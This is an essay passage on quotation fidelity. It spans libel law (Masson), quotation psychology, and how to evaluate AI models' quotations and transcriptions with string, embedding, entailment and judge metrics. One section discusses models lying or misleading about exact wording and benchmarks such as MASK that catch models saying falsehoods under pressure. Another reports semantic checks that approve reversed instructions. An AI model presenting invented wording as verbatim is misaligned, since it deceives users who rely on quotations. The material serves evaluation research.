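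People also judge their own stories by a loose standard. Dudukovic and colleagues cite a diary study in which participants admitted to distorting 61% of the stories they told about their own lives, but considered only 42% of their retellings inaccurate. In their own experiment, they asked 42 students to retell a story about a bartender's hectic night. Half were told to be amusing, and half to be precise and reuse the original words where possible. A rater who did not know each student's instructions gave the precise group an average accuracy score of 4.24 out of 5 and the amusing group 3.24.

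A fluent quotation also doesn't show that the speaker remembers the exact words. In *Deictic shift in the production of direct and indirect speech*, Li, Dijkstra and Zwaan (2023) had 114 people memorize the last line of a short dialogue and then report it, beginning with either "She said:" or "She said that". The indirect form can require changes such as "I" to "she". When it did, people began direct quotations sooner, after an average of 1,638 milliseconds compared with 1,795 for indirect ones. When no change was needed, the two forms took about equally long. The researchers expected direct speech to become the slower form once people had forgotten the exact wording, but a second experiment found the opposite, at least when direct speech was the form that required the change. Participants in that experiment only had to supply one missing word, so the result is weak evidence about long quotations,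 but it doesn't support the idea that people find quoting hard once they have forgotten the words.

Readers seem to take quotation marks as a sign that the wording matters. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people remembered the exact wording of a remark better when they read it as direct rather than indirect speech.

Speech act theory, which studies what people do by speaking, such as promising or warning, offers another account of the difference. *Speech act theory of quotation* (Oishi, 2025) argues that a direct quotation revives the original speaker's act for a new audience, whereas an indirect quotation reports that the act took place. If a direct quotation of the trial plan changes "may" to "will", the audience therefore seems to witness a commitment that nobody made. Oishi also discusses quotations that trail off into "blah, blah, blah". These are inexact, but the speaker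 shows where the original words stop. In print, an ellipsis or square brackets can do the same.

An AI system's answer about a contract has no tone of voice, and it often gives a clause number beside the quoted words, as a lawyer's letter would, so readers have good reason to take those words as the contract's exact wording. Clark and Gerrig's account therefore gives little excuse for an invented clause, although it explains why nobody objects to invented dialogue in a story the user asked for.

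Exact words also let readers check an interpretation. In *The Verbatim Access Effect* (2018), people doing a decoy task received the message "I'm not suggesting that you're responding too slowly", followed by a reminder to give the first response that came to mind. The message can easily imply the criticism it denies. When asked afterwards, participants who had access to the exact wording were significantly less likely to agree that they had received that criticism. Someone who read only the paraphrase "They told me I was too slow" could not check it against the original wording.

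### The test in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*

*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) is the U.S. Supreme Court's leading libel case on how far a quotation can depart from the speaker's words before the writer is liable. Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who had lost his post at the Sigmund Freud Archives. Janet Malcolm interviewed him and published a long, unflattering article in *The New Yorker* in 1983, much of it apparently in his own words. He sued over passages in quotation marks, six of which reached the Court. None of the six appeared in that form in more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said she had taken notes of other conversations, which Masson denied.

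When Masson called the book version "distorted" in a letter to the *New York Times Book Review*, Malcolm replied that he had said everything she quoted "almost word for word", and that "almost" referred only to corrections of syntax.

As a public figure, Masson had to prove that Malcolm published a defamatory statement knowing it was false, or with reckless disregard for whether it was. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore had to decide when an altered quotation is false, and it rejected a proposal from each side. Masson wanted any deliberate change to count as false, except corrections of grammar and syntax. The majority replied that interviewers who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and that even a taped remark needs punctuation and editing before publication. They also saw no way to separate such corrections from other changes except by asking what the words convey to a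 reasonable reader.

The lower court had gone to the other extreme and protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. The majority rejected this because quotation marks normally indicate the speaker's statement, not the writer's interpretation of it. Under the lower court's rule, journalists could present their own words as a speaker's without fear of liability.

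The majority settled on a test between the two. A deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it results in a material change in the meaning conveyed. They applied it to the six passages as follows:

| Malcolm's version | Closest material on the tapes | Could a jury find a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| Two senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him "much too junior" to be seen with | Yes |
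| Freud's house would have been a place of "sex, women, fun" | The library was "priceless"; elsewhere, talk of "great parties" there | Yes, but a closer question |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked it" | No |
| Of a remark that psychoanalysis is sterile: "I don't know why I put it in" | He put it in because he believed it | Yes |
| Analysts will call him, after Freud, "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | No other analyst shared his position | Yes |
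| Told that silence was honourable, he replied that they "had the wrong man" | He was also told that he would save face and might get his job back | Yes |

The last passage misleads mainly by omission, much like the trial plan excerpt that leaves out the condition. On the tape Masson is refusing a deal, but because the passage leaves out the other inducements, he seems to be refusing to do the honourable thing.

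The majority takes the meaning of a quotation to include both the content of the words and whatever the manner of speaking, or the fact that the person said it at all, conveys about the speaker. It gives the example of John Lennon's remark that the Beatles were more popular than Jesus. If a magazine had made up the remark, attributing it to Lennon could have damaged him whether or not the comparison was true.

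Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, disagreed with the test. Quotation marks assert that a person spoke the words, so in his view a reporter who knows otherwise has told a knowing falsehood, whatever the words mean. He complained that under the majority's rule "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." He would still have dismissed trivial cases, but at a different step. If Malcolm had falsely quoted Masson as saying that he wore contact lenses, the quotation would be knowingly false but not defamatory, so Masson's suit would fail. White used the claim view to decide whether a quotation was false and the harm view to decide whether anyone could sue over it. Separating the two questions is more useful for evaluating AI than the majority's single test, because evaluators can still record a harmless misquotation as false.

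White's argument is even stronger for AI systems that quote documents. The majority's practical reasons for leniency were the difficulties of working with notes, speech and punctuation. White objected that these did not justify misquoting someone when the writer had a tape, and a model that copies a sentence from a digital file faces none of them.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided only what a public figure must show about altered quotations to get a libel claim past one stage of a lawsuit. Masson still had to prove that the passages were defamatory under California law and that Malcolm knew they were false or was reckless about whether they were. According to *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, two jury trials followed the ruling. The second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness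 that libel requires.

A writer can therefore publish false quotations and still win in court, but editors can set a higher standard. *Ars Technica* retracted an article in 2026 because it contained AI-generated quotations that its source had never said. Libel law can also excuse a loss of meaning. In an earlier case, *Time* magazine reported a government commission's account of police brutality without mentioning that the account consisted of allegations from a civil complaint. The magazine won, partly because it was unclear whether the commission itself believed the allegations. Under gist fidelity, leaving out "allegedly" is a plain error because it changes how certain the claim is.

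### Errors, misleading quotations and lies

Suppose a user asks a model what the trial plan says about extensions, and the model answers that the plan states, "The study could run until 14 March if enrolment stays below 200." Those words are not in the plan. Anyone can establish the wording error by comparing the two texts. The answer is also misleading if readers in that setting take quotation marks to promise exact words. That depends on the readers, so judging it requires no evidence about the model. Whether the answer is a lie depends on what the model believed when it answered, and it could have produced the same sentence in different ways.

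The model might have misremembered. If the plan was only in its training data, it may have produced the words it took to be right. In that case, it mistakenly misled the user about the wording but did not lie. To conclude this, an evaluator needs some evidence that the model took the words to be exact, such as the model giving the same answer when nothing is at stake.

Alternatively, the model might have had the plan in its context and paraphrased it inside quotation marks. It may have used the marks loosely, as Wade and Clark's storytellers did, which would be misleading but still not a lie. To call it a lie, an evaluator would need evidence that the model represented the words as a paraphrase and that it meant the user to take them as the original. Evidence of the first alone cannot rule out careless punctuation.

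If the model adds "This is verbatim", the quotation marks are no longer ambiguous. The statement is false, and it is a lie if the model believed it was false and wanted the user to accept it. But having grounds to doubt something is different from doubting it, and libel law draws a similar line. Under the precedents that the U.S. Supreme Court applied in *Masson*, negligence is not enough, and a writer is reckless only if they "in fact entertained serious doubts" about the truth. A model that could have searched the document but didn't resembles the negligent writer. A model that writes in its reasoning that it can't recall the exact wording, and then labels the quotation verbatim, looks much more like the reckless one. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

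The evidence about Malcolm's state of mind suggests what an evaluator might look for. The Court noted that several passages matched the tapes except for particular phrases, that Malcolm had the tapes and no tight deadline, and that she had told her editor every quotation came from them. Her explanations of the unrecorded conversations had not been entirely consistent, and Masson argued that successive drafts showed deliberate changes. For a model, an evaluator could similarly look at whether it had the source and a chance to check it, whether it explicitly claimed to have checked, whether it was consistent between conversations, and what any drafts or reasoning show. The evidence about Malcolm was enough to put the question to a jury, which did not find recklessness.

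The MASK benchmark, which Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, is a more systematic way to separate lies from mistakes. For each question, the researchers put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as speaking for a company with something to hide, and record its statement. They also ask about the same fact in neutral settings and treat those answers as the model's belief. They measure honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but honest. Among the models they tested, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

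MASK does not test quotation, but its design would work for that purpose. An evaluator could tell a model that an editor will accept only word-for-word quotations, ask for one, and record whether the model calls it verbatim. In separate conversations with the same access to the source, the evaluator would then ask neutrally whether the quoted sentence is exact. If the model consistently says it is a paraphrase, the earlier label looks like a lie. If it consistently says the sentence is exact, the label was an honest mistake. If its answers vary, it may have had no settled belief about the wording, and the evaluator should record the error without calling it a lie. However, the neutral question may prompt the model to check the wording for the first time, so its answer could reflect what it can find out and not what it believed when it gave the quotation.

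*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) avoids the problem of belief by measuring only behaviour. Its 3,000 questions ask about things a model probably cannot know, including invented entities, events after its training data ends and values missing from a document it has been given. Each response is classed as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong answer. One score is the share of abstentions and hedged answers, and another is 1 minus the share of unqualified wrong answers. A third measures how well the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy when it gives an unqualified answer.

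The first two scores are easy to apply to quotation. Suppose a model receives 100 requests for exact quotations. It answers 85 without qualification, getting 60 exactly right and 25 wrong, and hedges or declines the other 15. Its restraint score is only 0.15, even though most of its unqualified quotations were correct. The second score, 0.75, is more informative because it reflects the 25 false claims of exact wording.

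Şenol and colleagues tested 14 models, and the combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all the models did very well at extracting information that a document contained. Skill at finding a passage is therefore weak evidence that a model will indicate when the passage does not exist. However, the questions were not about quotations, and 14 models is a small sample.

The scores cannot identify a lie, since an unqualified wrong answer may be sincere. But Şenol and colleagues use "epistemic honesty" more broadly, to mean making claims only as strongly as the evidence justifies. In that sense, it is dishonest for a model to write "verbatim" without checking, even if the claim is sincere. People may therefore disagree about whether a misquotation was "dishonest" because they are using the word in different senses.

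OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 says that by default its models should not mislead users, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out lies and false impressions intentionally created through technically true statements or selective framing. It also calls for calibrated confidence. Under both documents, an exact excerpt can be deceptive if it is deliberately misleading, but an accidental misquotation is not a lie. Anthropic's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so they leave room for invented dialogue in fiction and role-play.

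A model that is unsure of the wording can easily comply with either document by paraphrasing without quotation marks. White gave journalists the same advice in *Masson*.

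## How string measures and meaning measures score the same output

An evaluator with thousands of outputs needs a program to check them against their sources. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reviews 105 automatic methods. Among methods that compare an output with a reference text, it distinguishes lexicon-based measures, which compare words, from semantics-based measures, which try to compare meanings.

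### String measures

The simplest string measure is exact match, which is 1 if the output and the reference are identical and 0 otherwise. A looser version is 1 if the output occurs anywhere in the source. This suits quotations, which are usually only part of a document.

Both tests depend on normalization, the cleaning a program does before it compares two texts. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) flatten the layout, remove special characters and collapse repeated spaces. Without some cleaning, the excerpt from the trial plan would fail the occurrence test, because it has a full stop after "March" and the plan does not. But cleaning can erase real errors. A program that strips all punctuation turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", so it can't tell the two doses apart.

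Word error rate (WER) gives credit for partial matches. A program finds the smallest number of word substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*) that accounts for the difference between the two texts, and divides it by the number of words in the reference (*N*):

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

To find that smallest number, the program fills in a table. Let *d*(*i*, *j*) be the fewest edits that separate the first *i* words of the reference from the first *j* words of the output. Then *d*(*i*, 0) = *i*, *d*(0, *j*) = *j*, and every other entry is the smallest of three numbers:

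- *d*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, if the output lacks word *i* of the reference
- *d*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, if word *j* of the output is extra
- *d*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1), plus 1 if the two words differ

Character error rate (CER) is the same calculation with characters in place of words. Lee and colleagues use it for Chinese, which has no spaces between words. They also report edit-distance similarity, which for a reference *r* and an output *p* is:

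similarity = 1 − (character edits between *r* and *p*) / (length of the longer text)

This measure always lies between 0% and 100%, but WER can exceed 100%. If a model copied the 14-word trial sentence perfectly and then added a 20-word comment, the WER would be 20/14, or 143%.

The output with "will" in place of "may" has one word substitution, so its WER is 1/14, or 7%. Changing "may" to "will" takes four character edits, and the sentence has 70 characters without the full stop, so the CER is 6% and the similarity is 0.94.

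The paraphrase needs 12 substitutions and 2 deletions, so its WER is 14/14, or 100%. It shares five words with the original, but they come in a different order, and aligning any of them would increase the total number of edits. Aligning "14 March", for example, takes at least 16 edits. The excerpt lacks six of the original's words, so its WER is 6/14, or 43%, yet it passes the occurrence test.

WER therefore ranks the paraphrase last. It also can't separate "will" from a harmless synonym, because writing "study" for "trial" costs 7% too.

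The same thing happens in medical speech recognition. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of "there is some extra bleeding" becoming "there isn't some extra bleeding". That is one error in five words, a word error rate of 20%. The contraction "there's some extra bleeding" would score 40% because it replaces one word and drops another, even though it keeps the meaning.

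Ellis and colleagues asked two clinicians whether the errors in 298 transcribed patient remarks would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER and similar measures agreed with the clinicians' labels only moderately and not very consistently. Measures of overlapping word sequences, such as BLEU and ROUGE, did worst. Measures that use neural models to compare meaning did best, but even their scores differed little between harmless and dangerous errors.

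Choosing text for its word overlap can make a summary more misleading. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 systems. The two that picked sentences or fragments to maximize overlap with a human-written summary had the most problems, while the one that took the first three sentences of the article had the fewest.

WER is still a reasonable measure of wording. If the paraphrase appeared in quotation marks, a WER of 100% would be fair. But it is a mistake to treat a low error rate as evidence that the content is right. The same risk exists with historical documents, where text with a low CER can have serious errors.

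### Embedding similarity

Embeddings, the lists of numbers that Barman and colleagues used to imitate false memory, also provide the most common measure of similar meaning. A program treats the embeddings *u* and *v* of two texts as arrows and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way. The evaluator then picks a cutoff above which two texts count as equivalent.

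Cosine similarity can be high for a paraphrase that shares few words with its source, but it can also be high for a rewrite that reverses the meaning. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check on whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. The check flagged rewrites whose cosine similarity to the original fell below 0.60. One rewrite changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug...", and its score was 0.96. The check approved all 56 rewrites with changes of this general kind, as well as all 15 faithful rewrites. Changes from "must" to "should" were among the worst cases. In one of the two test sets, every one of them scored closer to the original than any faithful rewrite did.

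Frias's explanation is that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by changing most of the words. When he compared reversals and paraphrases that kept the same share of the original wording, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. So embeddings carry some information about the decision in a sentence, but a single cutoff mostly separates sentences by wording. The test sets were small and consisted of short instructions in a similar style, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

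The basic problem also appears in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), where adding "not" after "may" in a long sentence about grant funding left the cosine similarity at 0.98. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), a study of turning brain recordings into text, found that even a fixed output that ignored the recording could get a fairly high embedding score while its word and character error rates were near their maximum.

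### Entailment models

An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and returns three probabilities: that the hypothesis follows from the premise, that it contradicts the premise, and that it does neither (neutral).

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes SummaC, one method for longer texts. It compares every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary, keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, and averages these. The average can hide a single bad sentence. If nine sentences score 0.95 and an invented one scores 0.05, the summary still gets 0.86.

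The order of the two texts matters, as the trial example shows. In the table, "may" expresses permission, and the verdicts are those a perfect entailment model would return.

| Output | WER | Occurs in the source? | Does the source entail it? | Does it entail the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) exact copy | 0% | yes | yes | yes |
| (b) paraphrase | 100% | no | yes | not quite, because "extended" is gone |
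| (c) "will" | 7% | no | no | yes, because what a plan requires it also allows |
| (d) excerpt | 43% | yes | no | yes |

The last row may look odd, because everything in the excerpt is also in the plan. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a harmless omission. If the source is "it is cold and wet", the paper counts "it is cold and windy" as a hallucination but not "it is cold", which still follows from the source. Leaving out "and wet" weakens the claim, but leaving out "if fewer than 200 patients enrol" strengthens it, because the plan allows an extension only in that situation and the excerpt allows one in every situation.

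Entailment models can get this wrong. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested whether models assume that a sentence entails any clause inside it. One example was "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail that the senators ran. A model that makes this assumption will also accept the trial excerpt.

How well entailment models work depends heavily on the test. Gogoulou and colleagues gave models a source sentence with one good and one hallucinated paraphrase and asked which was which. A small entailment model scored 0.90 on the English examples (on F1, where 1 is perfect). The best language model, from the Llama 3 generation, averaged 0.86 but ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 depending on the prompt. But picking the worse of two sentences is easier than judging one alone. When Frias replaced the cosine check with an entailment model, it distinguished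 changed instructions from faithful rewrites fairly well on one test set (0.83, where 0.5 is chance) but hardly at all on a separately written one (0.53). In *Faithful by Design* (2026), the best entailment score correlated at only 0.30 with human ratings of clinical trial summaries, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims. Some of this disagreement may come from problems with the human labels.

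### Splitting an output into claims

A long answer can be right in nine places and wrong in one, so many evaluators split it into separate claims first. In RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit, a language model breaks both the output and the reference into short claims and checks each against the other text. Precision is the share of the output's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the output covers. The final score, F1, combines them:

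F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The result depends on how the model splits the source sentence into claims. Suppose it splits the trial sentence into "The trial may be extended to 14 March" and "The extension depends on fewer than 200 patients enrolling". This removes the condition from the first claim before anyone checks the output. The excerpt then matches that claim word for word, so it looks accurate but incomplete, with a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. If the model keeps the sentence whole, the excerpt's only claim has no support, and its precision is 0.

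*TriQua* (2026) tries to prevent this by keeping qualifiers attached to the facts they modify. It reports that a rival method, which reduces everything to a subject, a relation and an object, did well on simple biographies but much worse on more complex texts. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model often marked a multi-part claim as supported when the evidence covered only part of it.

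Nobody seems to have a rule for getting this right. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the label "undercutter" for evidence that supports a claim locally but is defeated by missing conditions or other context, but its checking system does not solve the problem.

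Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one works well for ordinary factual errors. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 questions with reference answers and made five versions of each answer, from a faithful paraphrase to one with most of its facts changed. A good measure's score should fall steadily as the errors increase, giving a rank correlation of −1. RAGAS, which splits answers, reached −0.95, while language models asked to grade the whole answer ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. Most of these judges were small, but splitting also did better when the model was the same. Llama 3.3 70B scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it only split the answers and an entailment model checked them. The published example mostly changes dates, names and descriptions, so the result is little evidence of how well splitting detects lost conditions.

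### LLM judges

An LLM judge gets the source, the output and instructions, and returns a verdict or score, often with reasons. It can in principle apply any standard an evaluator can describe, including gist and verbatim fidelity.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how seven judges respond to small edits when deciding whether a claim goes further than its evidence. The verdict should stay the same if an edit changes only the style, format or order of clauses, but it should change if human annotators have confirmed that the edit makes the claim stronger or broader.

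| Edit | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Format, style or order of clauses | 3–8% |
| Hedge removed | 21% |
| Condition removed | 38% |
| Claim extended to another domain | 45% |

The trial excerpt removes a condition, and changing "may" to "will" is close to removing a hedge, so these judges would miss both errors more often than not. The rates depend on a cutoff that Chen and colleagues chose to keep the judges stable under harmless edits. A stricter cutoff would catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms.

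A judge can do better on a narrower question. Ellis and colleagues used 218 of their labelled examples to refine the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a heavy penalty for missing a dangerous error. On 50 new examples, its labels matched the clinicians' final labels 90% of the time. The test was small, but the method is sensible because clinicians had defined the question and already answered it themselves.

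### CAP-Correctness: eight kinds of answer

Most tests of these measures use two labels, right and wrong, but *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) uses eight. Its dataset, CAP-Correctness, has 8,827 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a candidate answer and a label. The exam-style questions come from three existing collections. A language model wrote candidates to fit each label, one label at a time, and human annotators relabelled 1,638 of them, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.78).

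The table lists the classes from best to worst, with the first three tied. The examples use a hypothetical question, "Name three cities in Europe", with the reference answer "Paris, Rome, Madrid". The last column gives each class's average score, out of 100, on Yotkova and colleagues' own measure in the relabelled subset.

| Class | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid | 98.8 |
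| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain | 84.6 |
| Alternative correct | Oslo, Vienna, Prague | 36.7 |
| Correct with a valid addition | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals | 50.1 |
| Partial | Paris, Rome | 83.6 |
| Correct with an invalid addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo | 39.2 |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima, Osaka | 13.0 |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities | 3.2 |

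The measure, called CAP, first turns the question and each answer into a statement, such as "Oslo, Vienna and Prague are three cities in Europe". An entailment model then compares the reference statement *g* with the candidate statement *p* in both directions. Each direction gets the probability of entailment plus 0.3 times the probability of neutral:

*D*(*x* → *y*) = *P*(entailment) + 0.3 × *P*(neutral)

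CAP = 0.85 × *D*(*g* → *p*) + 0.15 × *D*(*p* → *g*)

On the 7,827 test examples, CAP's rank correlation with the intended order was 0.60. The next best measure, a learned one called COMET, reached 0.27, and BLEU reached 0.11. When two answers came from different levels, CAP scored the better one higher 78% of the time, compared with 61% for COMET and 50% for guessing. Of the 25 pairs of classes in which one should rank above the other, CAP's averages put 4 in the wrong order, COMET's put 9 and BLEU's put 14.

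Three of CAP's four mistakes involve correct alternatives, which on average scored below partial answers and even below answers with a false addition. The formula makes this almost inevitable, because Oslo, Vienna and Prague neither follow from Paris, Rome and Madrid nor contradict them. Both directions are therefore neutral, and the score is 0.3 however good the answer is. The fourth mistake comes from the unequal weights. A partial answer follows from the reference, the direction weighted 0.85, so it would score about 0.90 with a perfect entailment model. A correct answer with a true addition entails the reference but doesn't follow from it, so it would score about 0.41.

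Correct alternatives are common. When annotators sorted the answers that three language models gave to 1,000 of the questions, about 24% of GPT-4o's were correct alternatives, with an average score of 32. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct alternatives averaged 27, lower than the 39 for invalid answers. A team that used CAP to compare models would penalize a model for giving correct examples that differ from those in the reference.

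If every entailment verdict were correct, CAP would score the trial paraphrase at about 0.90 and both the "will" output and the excerpt at 0.41. That ranking is right for a summary. But a correct answer with a harmless true addition also scores 0.41, so the score alone doesn't show whether anything is wrong.

### Why an average hides both kinds of error

String measures show that the wording changed, but not whether the change matters. The occurrence test also misses any context the output left out around the copied words. Meaning measures miss changes in wording that preserve the meaning, so even a perfect entailment model would give a misquotation the top score if it meant the same as the original. The models in use also miss some changes of meaning, especially those that depend on a short word or a dropped condition.

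Since the two families miss different things, it is tempting to average them. Here is what happens to the trial outputs if the string score is 1 − WER and the meaning score is 1 when the source entails the output and 0 when it doesn't:

| Output | String score | Meaning score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) exact copy | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| (b) paraphrase | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| (c) "will" | 0.93 | 0 | 0.46 |
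| (d) excerpt | 0.57 | 0 | 0.29 |

The paraphrase and the "will" output get almost the same score, although the paraphrase is a good summary but a bad quotation, and the "will" output is wrong as either. If the occurrence test were the string score, the paraphrase and the excerpt would both get exactly 0.50.

Adding more measures doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found weak or no correlation between hallucination measures on two datasets, so the average depends a good deal on which ones the evaluator includes. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about judges. A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 1 for stability and 0 for sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit scores 0 for stability and 1 for sensitivity. Both can average 0.5 without reading the text.

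## Transcription: models that correct the text they should copy

A transcription is normally meant to reproduce every word and character of its source. Vision-language models (VLMs) don't always do this, even when the source is easy to read. Given an image of a page with the typo "prbolem", a VLM will often write "problem". Lee and colleagues give this example in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* and call the behavior rewriting. The output keeps the meaning but not the exact wording, and nothing in it shows that the text was changed.

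A VLM writes a transcription one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns every possible next token a probability, based on the image, the instructions and the text it has written so far. The image favours the letters on the page. The language prior, which comes from training on huge amounts of mostly well-spelled text, favours familiar words. Bayes' rule gives a simplified picture of how they compete:

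P(word | image) ∝ P(image | word) × P(word)

Suppose the image fits "prbolem" 50 times better than "problem", but the prior makes "problem" 1,000 times more likely. Combining the two makes "problem" 20 times more likely overall. This example shows how a VLM can get a perfectly legible word wrong, although a VLM does not calculate the two factors separately.

Traditional OCR programs such as Tesseract and docTR work mainly from the shapes of characters and have little or no language prior. They are more likely to misread a damaged "e" as "c" than to replace a misspelled word with the correct one.

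### FaithC4: 15 systems on deliberately misspelled pages

Most OCR benchmarks use clean text, where the words in the image match the model's prior, so a model can score as well by guessing as by reading. Lee and colleagues built the FaithC4 benchmark to separate the two. They altered some of the words in text from web pages and rendered the result as 1,455 single-page documents (500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean) in small but legible type. The altered text is the reference, so a system scores well only if it copies the errors.

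About 5% of the characters on each altered page differ from the original. There are three kinds of alteration:

- Scrambling rearranges the letters inside a word ("standard" becomes "sdanartd").
- Visual substitution uses letters that look similar ("stsndord").
- Random substitution uses any letters ("xkpmewqi").

The Chinese pages have only the last two, because Chinese has no spaces between words. General-purpose models received instructions to output all the text in the image, with no mention of typos.

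This table gives the rise in English word error rate, in percentage points, over the unaltered versions of the same pages. It includes 7 of the 15 systems.

| System | Type | Scrambled | Visual | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | general VLM | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.01 |
| docTR | traditional OCR | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| Tesseract | traditional OCR | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-specialized VLM | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
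| GPT-5.4-mini | general VLM | 1.94 | 1.98 | 0.59 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-specialized VLM | 3.42 | 2.48 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | general VLM | 6.90 | 6.77 | 3.21 |

General-purpose VLMs lost up to 6.9 points, OCR-specialized VLMs up to 3.4, and traditional OCR less than 0.8. InternVL had the 6.9-point loss, and no other general-purpose model lost more than 3.5. Gemini-3-Flash matched traditional OCR, so a general-purpose VLM can copy typos faithfully.

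Some of Lee and colleagues' results don't fit their claim that the same ranking of the three types holds in Chinese and Korean. On the Chinese pages, Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, lost no accuracy. On the Korean pages with random substitutions, Tesseract lost 3.59 points, more than any VLM, and it had already got about 40% of the words wrong on clean pages.

The rise in WER does not show how often a system restored the original word, so Lee and colleagues also sorted the errors on scrambled English words by what the system wrote instead. In 58.63% of its errors, olmOCR-2-7B rewrote the scrambled word as the original, correctly spelled one. Lee and colleagues describe such figures as shares of all the altered words, but this must be a mistake, because the four categories add up to 100% and none of them covers words that the system copied correctly. The figures are therefore shares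 of errors. olmOCR got only 4.81% of scrambled words wrong, so it rewrote about 2.8% of all scrambled words. Qwen3.5-4B rewrote the word in 27.35% of its errors, or about 0.8% of all scrambled words. Tesseract, docTR and Gemini-3-Flash rewrote none.

Altering some words also led to errors in others. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages. On scrambled pages, it got 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong, 7.3 times the clean rate. That is the largest increase Lee and colleagues report for a general-purpose model, but their table implies a larger one for olmOCR, from 0.42% to 3.76%, or about nine times. For traditional OCR, the error rate on unaltered words was between 1.2 and 2.7 times the clean rate.

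These errors account for most of the lost accuracy. Only about 7% of the words on a scrambled page are scrambled, so roughly nine-tenths of olmOCR's errors there are in unaltered words. Rewritten words contribute only about 0.2 of its 3.42 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that both problems have the same cause, because Qwen3.5-4B has both and Gemini-3-Flash has neither. They may be right, but the error rate also counts missing words, so a model that skipped a line would get a higher rate without correcting anything. In either case, knowing how many typos a document has isn't enough to predict how many errors its transcription will have.

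### Which words a model rewrites

Lee and colleagues highlighted one word in yellow on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to reply with only that word. The model gave the original word instead of the altered text on the page in 4.9% of cases with scrambled letters and 6.0% of cases with visual substitutions, but never when the letters were random. A random string like "xkpmewqi" does not resemble any word closely enough for the model's prior to favor one.

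The model rewrote 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, 3.2% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues describe this as a sharp cutoff, based on 20 rewritten words, two of which had seven letters. Zero rewrites in 138 words is fairly good evidence that long words are less likely to be rewritten, but the sample is too small to locate a cutoff.

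They also compared the model's internal states for the altered word and the original. The model has 36 layers, which process the input in turn. The two states were almost identical up to layer 12 (a cosine similarity above 0.999) and then diverged. In the last layer, the similarity averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for visual substitutions and 0.32 for random ones. In some early and late layers, the model also gave the altered word up to about twice as much attention, a measure of how heavily it draws on that part of the image.

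Of the 20 rewritten words, 19 were in the quarter of cases where the last layer's state had changed least. The model therefore rewrote almost one in five words in that quarter. The paper gives this rate as 4.66%, apparently because it divides by all the scrambled words. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model detects the alteration but rewrites the word anyway if its internal state stays close to the original.

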